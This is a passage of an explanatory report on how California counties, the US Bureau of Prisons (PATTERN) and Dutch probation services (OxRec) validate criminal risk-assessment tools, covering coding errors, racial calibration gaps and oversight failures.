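RDA Consulting also reported that the form fell short on internal reliability, a measure of how closely its items rise and fall together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For k items, it is:

k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. The form scored 0.63, below the minimum of 0.70 that analysts usually look for. A high alpha is desirable in a test of a single trait, such as anxiety, but the low score matters less here because a risk form can predict well by combining unrelated facts, such as a recent move and an old warrant.

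Whether two officers would give the same person the same score matters more. All nine officers told the firm they were confident of this, though only three routinely used the scoring guide. Some described trying to interview people who were falling asleep or in withdrawal, which makes the two drug questions hard to score. The firm did not test consistency directly by having two officers score the same interviews, but it recommended a quality team to work on it.

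Even a perfectly consistent score may have little effect on who is released. Yolo County Probation calls the form "only one factor" in its advice to the court, alongside interviews with the defendant and any victim. RDA Consulting had the department's recommendation for 161 releases, and judges had gone against it in 65 percent of them, partly because state law requires the department to recommend detention for certain serious charges until a public hearing.

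RDA Consulting has less reason than a developer to overstate the form's accuracy because it does not sell the form, but it does sell validations to agencies like Yolo's. Its *Enhancing Equity in Pretrial Procedures* says that the firm's own studies and the state's show that these tools "accurately predict risk." For Yolo, that fairly describes the result for missed court dates but not for new offenses.

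### Riverside's software contract

Riverside County has far more cases than Yolo, but its records do not make clear who validates its tool. Its *Submittal to the Board of Supervisors* (2024) asked the board to accept state money for pretrial services. It said the probation department would use a tool that "must be validated," and that Equivant already had a contract to supply a risk assessment application that complied with Senate Bill 36. The memo does not name the tool or anyone who would validate it.

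An application is the software staff use to enter answers and get a score. It may run a formula that somebody else designed, so Riverside's contract with Equivant doesn't mean that the county uses COMPAS or that Equivant tests the tool. Software can help a county store its scores and publish the points, but somebody still has to compare the scores with actual outcomes. If Equivant did that, the study would come from a company with an interest in the result.

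Riverside does have an older outside study, Community Resources for Justice's *Riverside Pretrial Assistance to California* (2017), published two years before the law. It tested the Virginia tool in the county, examined how the tool performed for different groups, and proposed a revised version. If the county has since adopted that version, it needs a new validation.

### What other counties have posted

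Documents from 13 counties give a rough idea of how others complied. These documents are easy to find online, so the sample probably underrepresents counties that posted nothing.

Los Angeles and Sonoma, like Sacramento, have state studies of their own cases, the Judicial Council of California's *Los Angeles PSA Validation* (2021) and *Sonoma PSA Validation* (2023). San Francisco, which was not in the pilot, has a study by two researchers, Skog and Lacoe's *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (2021). Officials there also wrote rules that turn each score into a recommendation, with exceptions for certain charges, so an accurate score does not guarantee a sound recommendation.

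Shasta hired a consultant to test the Virginia tool. The supporting material in Brisolara's *VPRAI Appendices* includes interviews with the probation assistants who worked with the tool. San Luis Obispo's evidence is weaker. A slide in San Luis Obispo County Probation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2021) cites a Harvard lab's February 2021 validation of the PSA but does not give the source of the data. Fresno posted the state's 2021 study, which contains no Fresno cases because the county was not in the pilot.

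Siskiyou County's *SB36 Pretrial Compliance* is mostly a summary of the law that matches the official digest in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2019) almost word for word. The summary still begins "This bill would require," although the bill became law in 2019. The page refers readers to supporting documents for the tools the county uses but reports no results itself.

| County | Evidence | Date | Study of its own cases |
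|---|---|---|---|
| Yolo | Consultant's study | April 2024 | Yes |
| Sonoma | State study | January 2023 | Yes |
| Sacramento | State study | July 2022 | Yes |
| Los Angeles | State study | July 2021 | Yes |
| San Francisco | Researchers' study | 2021 | Yes |
| Riverside | Nonprofit's study | 2017 | Yes |
| Shasta | Consultant's study | Undated | Yes |
| San Luis Obispo | Citation of a Harvard study | February 2021 | Unclear |
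| Fresno | State study of other counties | June 2021 | No |
| Calaveras | Link to the council's website | Undated | No, too few cases |
| Sutter | Calaveras and Tuolumne data | Undated | No |
| Mono | Modoc data | Undated | No |
| Siskiyou | Summary of the law | Undated | None on the page |

Seven of the 13 counties have a study of their own cases. The law allows at most three years between studies, and only Yolo's, among those with dates, is less than three years old. Some of the other counties may have newer studies, but the law requires agencies to publish them, and a defense lawyer looking for one would probably find these documents first. The pages from Calaveras, Sutter, Mono and Siskiyou give no AUC, number of cases or results by race.

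### Late money and small jails

Counties outside the pilot could reasonably feel that the state had required more than it funded. *California 2019 SB36 Chaptered* (LegiScan, 2019), the enacted text, exempts agencies without enough funding from supplying data for the state's annual reports, but not from validating. The governor approved the budget bill that funds Riverside's program on July 12, 2021, eleven days after the first validations were due. Riverside's board accepted its first agreement a year later.

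For 2024–25, Riverside County expected to receive about $4.2 million, of which $2.9 million would go to probation. The agreement allows spending on staff, software, and collecting and cleaning data, all of which validation requires. But the court can end the agreement if the state withdraws the money, which makes it risky to hire a permanent analyst.

In principle, a county can avoid the duty to validate by not scoring anyone, but Riverside's agreement requires a risk assessment of nearly everyone who stays in jail after booking and is eligible for release.

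PPIC, a California policy research institute, considers local testing critical, in part because developers built many tools using data that did not include Latino or Asian American populations. It also acknowledges that many counties may not have enough cases to test a tool alone. Money would not solve that shortage, but PPIC suggests that counties share data.

In the pilot, Modoc, Napa, Nevada, Sierra and Yuba all used the Ohio form and had 110 usable cases between them after about 15 months. At that rate, they could pool about 264 cases after three years, enough for the council to report an overall AUC for small counties without Ventura's cases dominating it. Testing for racial bias requires at least 1,000 cases, which would take more than eleven years to collect.

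## The US federal prison tool that must be re-examined every year

The federal Bureau of Prisons releases about 40,000 people a year, so it can gather enough cases to test a risk tool for racial bias without waiting a decade. It also has its own research office and access to nationwide arrest records. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the attorney general to review and validate the Bureau's tool every year and publish the results, while California gives its counties three years.

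Outside researchers soon found that errors in the tool had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category, and the Justice Department eventually corrected the errors. The researchers also found that the tool overstated Black prisoners' risk of rearrest compared with White prisoners', a disparity that had grown by the most recent review, in August 2024.

### What a score decides

The tool is called PATTERN, short for Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. It estimates how likely someone is to be arrested again, or returned to federal custody, within three years of release. Men and women each have two scales, one for any new arrest and one for violence. The Bureau of Prisons uses whichever scale gives the higher risk level.

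Under the First Step Act, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programs or activities. Those who keep a minimum or low risk rating over two assessments earn 15 days. Someone who takes part all year would earn about six months of credit at the higher rate and four at the lower. Prisoners can use the credits to move early to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release, but they generally need a minimum or low rating to do so. Someone rated medium can collect credits for years without being able to use them, unless the warden makes an exception.

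Some prisoners cannot earn a low rating even if they behave well. On the scale that estimates the risk of any new arrest, a man under 26 gets 35 points for his age and up to 40 for his criminal history. Completing eleven or more programs takes off 12 points, and work training, a diploma and having no drug problem take off another 10. With all these deductions, a man under 26 with the maximum criminal history score would still have 53 points, above the low-risk limit of 39. Among men released in fiscal year 2019, aging accounted for about a third of the average drop in scores on this scale between the first and last assessments.

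### Mistakes in the formula

Congress allowed 210 days to develop the tool, and a government shutdown took up some of that time. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired three researchers in April 2019, and the department released the tool, called PATTERN, that July. The developers had records on 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015. They built the formula on two-thirds of them and tested it on the rest, getting AUCs of 0.77 to 0.80. The Bureau of Prisons began scoring prisoners with a revised version in January 2020.

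In August 2020 the National Institute of Justice hired two other researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to carry out the yearly review. They received the developers' data and code, and by the fall they had found mistakes in the code and the published score sheets. The institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) lists the mistakes.

The score sheet for violence by women gave twice the correct points for criminal history, so the longest record was enough by itself for a medium rating. Two other scales had the wrong points for recent serious misconduct, and one had a wrong cutoff. The mistakes in the data behind the formula affected more people:

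| What the item was meant to measure | What the developers' data measured |
|---|---|
| Age at assessment | Age at release |
| Programs completed | Programs joined |
| Work in prison industries, as one program | Each day of work, as a separate program |
| Residential drug treatment | Only nonresidential treatment, if the person had completed both |
| Misconduct up to the assessment | Misconduct up to release |

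A mistake in one item can distort the points for others, because the model sets them all together. When Hester and Labrecque reran the developers' method on corrected data, 37 of the 60 weights changed. They then applied both versions to the 130,669 people in custody on November 28, 2020. The Bureau's research office did the same calculation separately and got the same results.

The correction changed the risk level of 14,170 people, or 11 percent. It moved 5,478 of them across the line between low and medium, which matters most for early release. The old formula had rated 2,893 of these people too high to qualify, and had rated the other 2,585 low when they should have been medium or high.

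A validation that only compared scores with outcomes would probably have missed all of these mistakes. On the scale for any new arrest, the AUC for men was 0.79 before the correction and 0.78 after. Hester and Labrecque found the mistakes because they could read the code, which an agency using COMPAS cannot do.

### Fifteen months to a corrected version

The first version of the review, published on January 20, 2021, said the Bureau would reassess all 14,170 people. A revised version reduced the number to 1,745, those affected by the errors in the score sheets and cutoff. A footnote explains that the attorney general had not approved new weights. The other errors stayed in the formula until April 2022, when the department adopted a corrected version, PATTERN 1.3.

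The institute wrote that the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn credits, because the pandemic had kept prisoners from taking part in programs. But the Bureau was also using PATTERN scores as one factor in deciding whom to send home during the pandemic, so a wrong rating could have helped keep someone in prison while the virus was spreading there.

The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes errors made when staff added up the points by hand. When the Bureau's researchers recalculated the scores from its records, more than 20 percent of prisoners had a different risk level from the one staff had entered, about twice as many as the mistakes in the formula had affected. Staff had saved only the final level, so the researchers had to collect paper forms to find out which items had caused the discrepancies.

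The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021. This removes arithmetic mistakes, but a software error can now affect everyone scored, as Dutch probation services discovered with their own tool.

### What national data made possible

The first review postponed the validation that the law required, because the formula needed correcting first. The next three tested PATTERN 1.3:

| Published | Who was tested | AUC |
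|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Nobody | – |
| December 2021 | 155,061 releases, fiscal years 2014–2017 | 0.75–0.79 |
| March 2023 | People released in fiscal year 2018 | 0.76–0.78 |
| August 2024 | 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019 | 0.75–0.78 |

The 2018 figures come from the Office of Justice Programs' *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, and the 2019 figures come from the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024).

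These AUCs are higher than those usually reported for COMPAS, and much more precise than a county's estimates. For men released in 2019, the confidence interval for the AUC of the any-new-arrest scale runs from 0.771 to 0.780. The institute could use 94 percent of the 42,717 releases from 2019 that it started with, a far larger share than California's first statewide study could use.

The selective labels problem is also much smaller here because most federal prisoners, including those with high scores, eventually finish their sentences and are released.

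Even national data can contain too few rearrests to assess the tool for small groups. Of the 96 Asian women released in 2019, one was later arrested for violence. The August 2024 review still reports an AUC of 0.716 for this group, which means only that this woman scored higher than about 72 percent of the other 95.

The reviewers have also become less independent of the tool. Hester and Labrecque recalculated its weights for PATTERN 1.3, so each later review tests a formula they helped make. *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) presents what a Justice Department summary calls the tool's first external validation, but Gwinn appears to have co-written the developers' article about PATTERN. The reviews still report many unfavorable results, so deliberate favoritism is unlikely. A new team might still question choices that the current one inherited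 or made.

### The same score, a different risk

In its first review, the institute wrote that PATTERN appeared "well-calibrated in terms of race and ethnic neutrality." Its evidence was that the AUCs for different racial groups were all between 0.75 and 0.80. But similar AUCs don't show that a given score means the same risk in every group.

Hester and Labrecque tested this in the December 2021 review by comparing people of different races who had the same score. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group's rate of rearrest or return to custody differed from that of White people of the same sex. A minus sign means the tool overstated the group's risk relative to White people's.

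| Group | Released 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | −0.5 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −6.6 |
| Hispanic men | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Asian men | −7.4 | −8.3 | −7.7 | −9.3 |
| Native American men | +13.7 | +15.3 | +14.1 | +12.5 |
| Black women | −5.8 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic women | −5.8 | −5.3 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Native American women | +12.2 | +11.8 | +13.0 | +11.1 |

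All of these differences are statistically significant except the first one for Black men. They are averages, and the gap can be wider at the cutoffs between risk levels, where it matters most. Among women released in 2014 and 2015 who scored at the cutoff between low and medium risk, about 44 percent of Black and Hispanic women returned to custody or were rearrested, compared with 54 percent of White women.

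Black men released in 2019 had 0.71 times the odds of rearrest of White men with the same score. Each extra point raises the odds by 5 to 6 percent, so the gap is equivalent to six or seven points, about as much as a man can take off his score by completing two or three programs. A Black man with 45 points, a medium rating, is about as likely to be rearrested as a White man with 39, a low rating.

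The scale for violence erred in the opposite direction, with Black men arrested for violence 4 to 5 percentage points more often than White men with the same score.

Low ratings predicted outcomes poorly for Native Americans. Among men released in 2019 whom the main scale rated minimum or low, 53 percent of Native Americans were rearrested or returned to custody, compared with 26 percent of White men. The institute suspects that missing records are part of the reason. Tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest records to a national police network until recently, and a person's score will be too low if past arrests are missing.

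### What the Justice Department did about it

California's law only requires counties to measure bias, while the First Step Act requires the attorney general to update the tool so that disparities are "reduced to the greatest extent possible," according to the text on PocketLaw. The act sets no target or deadline and lets the attorney general decide which revisions are appropriate. An independent committee of experts had advised on the tool, but under the statute on GovInfo, its term ended two years after the tool's release. If those two years are counted from July 2019, the term ended in July 2021, five months before the review that reported the disparities.

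The department's main change was to move the cutoffs. The new ones date from May 7, 2022, according to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets*. On the main scale, the highest score that counts as low risk rose from 32 to 39 points for men and from 34 to 38 for women.

The new cutoffs probably helped many people. Among men who stayed out of trouble after release, the main scale rated 50 percent of Black men and 24 percent of White men medium or high risk in the 2017 group, under the old cutoffs. In the 2019 group, under the new ones, the figures were 41 and 19 percent. But Black men were still more than twice as likely as White men to get a false alarm, and the rearrest rate among men rated minimum or low risk rose from 23 to 27 percent. Moving a cutoff also doesn't make the same score mean the same risk for Black and White prisoners.

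Hester and Labrecque tried adjusting individual items, but a change that helps one group can make the error worse for another. Separate formulas for each race would raise the same constitutional doubts as in California. The department also asked for outside advice, and the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* collects comments from two sessions in September 2022.

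A more promising idea is to predict new convictions instead of arrests. If police arrest Black people on weaker evidence, some of those arrests will not lead to convictions, and a tool built on convictions would not count them. In September 2023, the Bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect the data. Nearly a year later, the institute could not say when the data would be ready.

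### Yearly reviews that stopped being yearly

The second review came 11 months after the first, the third 15 months after the second, and the fourth 17 months after the third. The institute promised a fifth for the following year, but none seems to have appeared by December 2026, 28 months after the fourth. The attorney general's separate yearly reports to Congress seem to have stalled too. In November 2025, the report at the top of the Bureau of Prisons' list, a web page called *AG Reports on FSA*, was still one from June 2024.

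The missing review matters more than the earlier ones because it was meant to cover people released from October 2019 to September 2020, some of whom the Bureau had scored while they were in prison. Everyone in the earlier studies had left prison before the Bureau began using PATTERN, so researchers calculated their scores afterward from old files. Nearly seven years after the tool went into use, no published yearly review has tested the scores the Bureau used to decide who could leave early.

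Scores that researchers calculate afterward can differ from the ones prisoners get. According to the August 2024 review, the Bureau gives people waitlisted for high school equivalency classes the same credit as people enrolled in them, but the formula the researchers tested does not. The difference is at most three points, but the first review found the same kind of mismatch.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 29,934 people who had earned enough credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement between March and December 2024. In February 2026, it reported that the Bureau of Prisons had not applied all the credits for 71 percent of them, as quoted in BOP Reform's *Following the Law Is Not Decarceration* (2026). An accurate low-risk rating is of limited use to someone whose credits the Bureau doesn't apply. In September, the Bureau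 (2026) announced a new office to oversee the credits and monitor compliance with the law, but the office's listed responsibilities don't include testing PATTERN.

### Whether the yearly duty worked

The duty to re-examine the tool clearly worked for catching coding mistakes. The developers, the department and its expert committee had all missed them, but two outsiders with access to the code found them within months. The department published a detailed account that reflected badly on its own work. Without the law, the Bureau might still be using the original formula.

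Repeating the tests was also worthwhile because a single validation on people released in 2014 and 2015 would have found no significant gap between Black and White men on the main scale. The gap became visible in the 2016 group and had more than tripled by 2019.

But the department has known for five years that the tool overstates Black prisoners' risk of rearrest, and it still uses the tool without having found a formula that fixes the problem. An agency has little reason not to correct a coding mistake once someone finds it, because there is a right answer, whereas reducing a racial disparity means choosing between accuracy, equal treatment and legal risk. The law requires the attorney general to study that choice every year but sets no date for making it. Staff judgment might be just as biased, which is a reason to keep the tool while improving it, but that doesn't excuse letting the reviews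 lapse.

Money made much of this possible. In *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019), the Department of Justice promised to provide the full $75 million that the Act authorized for that fiscal year, which had to pay for prison programs as well as the tool. Few counties could hire a review team, check its calculations with their own researchers and then rebuild the formula. Yolo's probation department could pay for a study of the Ohio form, but it had not built the form and did not hold the developers' data, so its consultants would have had no way to know if the developers had counted program days as completed programs.

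## Dutch probation's seven years with the wrong formula

The Dutch probation services incorrectly programmed a published formula that its developers had tested on 15,401 Dutch people, whereas the mistakes in PATTERN were in the formula itself and the data behind it. From 2018 the Dutch tool, OxRec, applied the prisoners' formula to people outside prison, and the formula for people outside prison to anyone who had served six months or more. Nobody noticed until the Justice and Security Inspectorate, a government watchdog, read the code in 2025. By then officers were using OxRec about 43,500 times a year.

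### From Swedish prisons to Dutch probation

Three organizations do probation work in the Netherlands: a national service, a branch of the Salvation Army and a foundation for people with addictions. They advise prosecutors, judges and the prison service on how likely someone is to reoffend and which conditions, such as treatment, might reduce the risk. An officer first looks into nine areas of the person's life, including housing, money and friends, then answers 13 questions in the OxRec software. OxRec estimates the chance of any new offense, and of a violent one, within one and two years. For any new offense, a 30 percent chance counts as medium risk and 50 percent as high.

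The services wanted a formula partly because officers often never learn whether the people they assess reoffend. For the same reason, officers were unlikely to notice that the scores were wrong.

Researchers at Oxford University built OxRec in 2016 from records on 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used Cox regression, a method for estimating how quickly an event happens. Each answer adds a weight to a total or subtracts one. In a standard model of this kind, the risk is then:

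1 − S^exp(total)

S is the chance that someone with a total of zero does not reoffend during the period. On the violence scale, misusing drugs adds 0.4117 to the total, which multiplies the estimated rate of offending by about 1.5. Being a woman subtracts 1.364, which cuts the rate to about a quarter.

Before adopting OxRec, the services asked its developers to validate it on Dutch offenders from 2011 and 2012. Seena Fazel, lead author of the resulting 2019 study, had also co-written the research showing that designers report better results for their own tools. In this study, OxRec still considerably overestimated the risk of Dutch offenders, and its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The developers scaled all the predictions down so that they were right on average, but kept the Swedish weights.

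Those weights did not fit Dutch practice well. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the inspectorate's report, the Dutch definitions differ from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 questions. In Sweden, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children.

The Dutch version also leaves out two of the original characteristics. The services dropped migration background because scoring people on it would be direct ethnic discrimination, and severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the validation had no data on it. Removing a characteristic soundly requires recalculating all the other weights. The software instead gives everyone 30.75 percent of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of Swedish prisoners who had one, and treats everyone as free of severe mental illness. This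 can work for estimating a large group's average risk, but it scores a person with psychosis too low.

### Three faults in the code

The inspectorate compared the services' program with the published papers and found three faults, all present since 2018.

The swapped formulas made the biggest difference. They raised the scores of people outside prison and lowered those of prisoners.

The software also classified prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners. Because the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners were swapped, this error gave them the correct one. Fixing the swap alone would therefore have given them the wrong formula. The services fixed the swap in autumn 2025, according to the justice ministry's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The letter refers to several changes, but it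 is unclear whether they included a fix for the second fault.

The third fault was a wrong weight for drug problems in the formula for predicting any new offense. The programmers had entered 0.512 instead of 0.571, which lowered the estimated rate of reoffending for people with drug problems by about 6 percent. Someone whose risk should be exactly 50 percent, just inside the high category, would get about 48 percent and a medium rating.

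### What the 21 percent means

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectorate generated every possible set of answers, more than 2.9 million combinations. It calculated the risk for each one twice, first as the developers intended and then as the services' software did, and the two results never matched exactly.

| | Any new offense | Violent offense |
|---|---|---|
| Risk underestimated | 75% | 58% |
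| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For any new offense, about 21 percent of the combinations ended up in the wrong category. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), puts wrong assessments higher, at "approximately a quarter of the recommendations." The inspectorate may have rounded up, or it may have counted anyone with at least one wrong category, for any offense or for violence. Based on the table, that share must be between 21 and 27 percent, but the inspectorate did not publish it.

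The word "recommendations" is a bigger problem than the rounding, because the simulation counted possible combinations of answers, not people, and gave each combination the same weight. Half of the combinations describe women and half describe people with a severe mental illness, which can't be true of the people Dutch probation officers see. The true number of wrong categories a year could therefore be much lower or higher than the 9,000-plus obtained by multiplying 21 percent by 43,500.

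It is also unclear whether the tool mostly underestimated or overestimated risk. The form has four categories for time in prison, and the swap lowered scores in the three that are six months or longer. If the simulation counted all four equally, three-quarters of its combinations had lowered scores, which may be why 75 percent of the risks came out too low. But officers also score suspects and people serving sentences outside prison, and the swap raised the scores of both groups. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) repeated the inspectors' statement that the tool had underestimated the risk "in most cases." That is true of the simulated combinations, but overestimates may have been just as common among real people.

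The 21 percent also includes the effect of leaving out migration background and severe mental illness. Fixing the programming faults would therefore not remove all of it, although the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid attributed the whole figure to them. The simulation used the original formula as its benchmark, and that formula scores people by migration background, so the inspectorate was partly measuring the software against a version that the services could not lawfully have used.

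The inspectorate could have avoided most of these difficulties by running both versions on a sample of real cases. The services apparently still have the answers officers entered, since the inspectorate suggested the services could have used data collected since 2018 to recalculate the weights.

### Nobody tested the installed software

OxRec had a peer-reviewed validation on Dutch data, which Wisconsin lacked for COMPAS. But the researchers had tested the formula on old records, and the services' programmers then wrote their own version for the officers' computer system. Nobody checked that it gave the same results. The AUC of 0.68 applies to the researchers' formula, which the services had never installed correctly.

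The services could have tested the installed software by inventing a few people, calculating their risks by hand from the published formula, and comparing the results with what the software showed. Two people who were identical except that one was a prisoner would have been enough to reveal the swap. Unlike a validation, this test needs no court records, follow-up period or minimum number of cases, so even Modoc County could do it.

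Repeating the validation with scores from the live system might not have revealed the error. If the two formulas use the same Swedish weights and differ only in a constant, swapping them doesn't change the order of people within each group, so the AUC for prisoners would be the same with either formula. A calibration check on each group would have been more likely to reveal it, because it would have shown prisoners reoffending more often than predicted and everyone else less often.

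In 2020, Michiel van Nispen, a member of parliament, asked how much insight the probation services had into OxRec's source code. Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection, assured parliament that the services did have insight into the algorithm, because its developers had filed a research protocol in advance and published their methods in peer-reviewed articles that anyone could read (Van Nispen and Dekker, *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming*, 2020).

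All of that was about how Oxford had developed the formula. Van Nispen had asked about code, and the code in the services' own system had been wrong for two years. Dekker was probably not trying to mislead anyone, since a minister can easily take a peer-reviewed validation as proof that the tool in use works. When Van Nispen asked about margins of error, Dekker cited the same Dutch study and said OxRec predicted as well as comparable tools.

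### The warning about neighborhoods

Van Nispen's questions followed an article by law professor Gijs van Dijck about another possible flaw. OxRec uses a person's postcode to give their neighborhood a score based on social and economic data. Van Dijck argued that this could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighborhoods.

The services replied that the Dutch version does not ask about ethnicity, and that the neighborhood score changes the predicted risk by only 0 to 2 percent on average. Fazel co-wrote the reply, so the services relied on the tool's developer for both their defense and their validation. Dekker referred parliament to the same article and argued that the score measures social and economic status, not ethnicity.

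This does not answer Van Dijck's objection that the two overlap. Citing the small effect as a defense also weakens the case for using the neighborhood score. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards neighborhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality, and accepts them in risk profiling only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the predictions. If the neighborhood score barely changes the result, it can't improve the predictions much. Dekker, however, had told parliament that it made them more reliable.

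The inspectorate concluded in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that the services had met none of the conditions it checked and that using the two variables this way was prohibited. It based the second conclusion on the type of variable, not on a comparison of scores or errors between ethnic groups. The services had not made that comparison in the five years since Van Dijck's warning, so nobody has established whether OxRec disadvantages people with a migration background, or by how much.

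European data protection law requires a formal assessment of the risks before an organization uses software to profile people. The services had none for OxRec or their three sex-offense tools, and the one for their advice process as a whole did not mention algorithms. A privacy assessment would probably not have uncovered the swapped formulas, but it would have required somebody to write down what the tools did and what could go wrong.

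### Sex-offense tools with older evidence

For men suspected or convicted of sexual offenses, officers also use Static-99R and two related tools from the same developers: STABLE-2007, which covers traits that can change slowly, such as impulsiveness, and ACUTE-2007, which covers circumstances that can change quickly, such as access to potential victims. Canadian researchers tested Static-99R on Indigenous men.

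| Tool | Uses per year, 2023–24 | Validation on Dutch offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Static-99R | About 1,500 | AUC of 0.74, on data from 1995–2002 |
| STABLE-2007 | About 1,100 | None known |
| ACUTE-2007 | About 400 | None known |

The inspectorate found no faults in the code for any of these tools, but the evidence behind them has gaps. The services did not commission the Static-99R study. It covered prisoners and patients in institutions, but the services also score men who have not been convicted or imprisoned. The study did not check calibration, so nobody knows whether Dutch men in the high-risk category reoffend at the expected rate.

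The services should have enough cases to evaluate the Static-99R. At 1,500 uses a year, they would have about 4,500 assessments from their first three years with the tool, all now more than five years old. Even if only 5 percent of the men had committed another sexual offense, there would be about 225 reoffenders to study, twice the number in the usual guidelines.

Officers could also misread the results. On Static-99R, "high" starts at a 19.6 percent chance of reoffending. On OxRec, the same figure would be low for any new offense and medium for violence. Different thresholds may be reasonable for different crimes, but for the sex-offense tools the software shows officers only points and a category, not a percentage. The manual also tells officers to combine the results when they use more than one of these tools, but the software doesn't do this for them.

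European AI law is unlikely to correct this imbalance. The inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act because a computer derived its weights from data, and it expects most of the act's requirements to apply to the tool from August 2030. The services had assumed that the act did not cover OxRec because the tool does not keep learning. The inspectorate believes the act does not apply to the sex-offense tools, because people chose their points. The act would therefore impose strict requirements on OxRec, the only one of the four tools that the services had validated, and none on two tools with no known Dutch validation.

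### Whether the scores mattered

The services' main defense is that OxRec only supports an officer's judgment. They describe it as a "mirror" in which officers check their own conclusions, and under their policy it does not decide the outcome. DutchNews.nl reported that Jessica Westerik, director of the national service, could not rule out that the errors had led to early releases or longer sentences, but told Dutch television that this was very unlikely.

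In 2023 and 2024, officers' final ratings matched OxRec's in 78 percent of cases. This doesn't prove that officers followed the tool, because a good officer and a good formula will often agree. A more informative 2021 study by VU Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on officers' overall ratings, and that for violence the OxRec score had the most influence. The researchers still did not consider the tool decisive.

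The services also presented OxRec in ways that encouraged officers to follow it. The software showed the score just before asking for a final rating, and officers who disagreed had to explain why. A training podcast compared the reliability of an officer's own judgment to flipping a coin. It also suggested that officers who saw a medium risk in someone OxRec rated as low could check whether the percentage was one or two points from the boundary. Because of the faults, the percentages for any new offense were off by about five points on average.

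Two of the ministry's statements also suggest that the tool mattered. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), officials preparing the state secretary for the report's publication wrote that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial. Claudia van Bruggen, who took over as state secretary soon afterward, told parliament that suspending OxRec had taken time to prepare because it affected the daily work of so many officers, which suggests that they did more than glance at the tool.

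The inspectorate did not investigate how the errors affected advice or sentences. It found 97 published court rulings that mention OxRec, but Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings. In Coenradie and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the state secretary answered no when asked whether anyone had demonstrably received a heavier punishment because of the algorithms. This answer gives little reassurance because nobody appears to have checked.

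In Van Bruggen's *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary argued that nobody can now determine whether officers would have given different advice, because their judgment can't be reconstructed. This is probably true, but the services could still recalculate the scores, as the US Bureau of Prisons did for everyone in its custody. Officers could then review the cases of people still in prison or under supervision whose risk category had been wrong.

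### What the inspectorate had

The inspectorate's first investigation of algorithms ran from January to October 2025. The inspectorate found the faults without special access. The formula was public, and the services owned the code, its version history and the design documents. Unlike most of the California counties, they also had plenty of cases.

No person or committee at the probation services was responsible for the tools or had the job of checking them. Knowledge about the tools was scattered across the three organizations, advice on maintaining them was ad hoc, and the directors made the decisions. The services had no policy for validating the tools periodically and too few software tests to catch a programming error. The inspectorate had written standards for government algorithms and people who could read code and run a simulation, and it had played no part in the decision to adopt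 OxRec. It also asked questions that the services had not asked themselves, and interviewed Van Dijck, the data protection authority and the human rights institute.

A body new to the subject found the mistake in less than a year, after users had missed it for seven. This is encouraging for other governments, since a small team can run the same kind of check on any tool whose code it can see. But because the body was new to the subject, none of its inspections could have caught the mistake before 2025.

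### The pause and the repairs

The inspectorate warned the services' directors in July 2025, and the ministry heard about the findings around the same time. The inspectorate thought it logical to suspend OxRec if the services could not fix all the faults quickly. The services objected that this would seriously disrupt their work, and kept using the tool until February 12, 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 times between the warning and the pause, including some uses before the services had fixed the swap.

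Officers now assess the risk of reoffending without OxRec, and a colleague checks their work. Officers still use the sex-offense tools, because the ministry did not think the findings required a pause.

The services accepted all of the inspectorate's recommendations. They promised to verify the whole program before using OxRec again, set up a protocol for evaluating their tools, and study whether the neighborhood and income questions are discriminatory. They also commissioned the missing privacy assessment for OxRec and asked the ministry for money. Van Bruggen said the services would remove a variable only if it led to unjustified discrimination. He agreed with a member of parliament that ignoring such factors could make the predictions less realistic.

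The government's Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, lists the tool as "in development" and notes that the Dutch validation is being repeated. The services last changed the entry on February 16, four days after the report came out. The entry describes the choice of weights as scientifically based and human involvement as always meaningful, but does not mention the programming faults.

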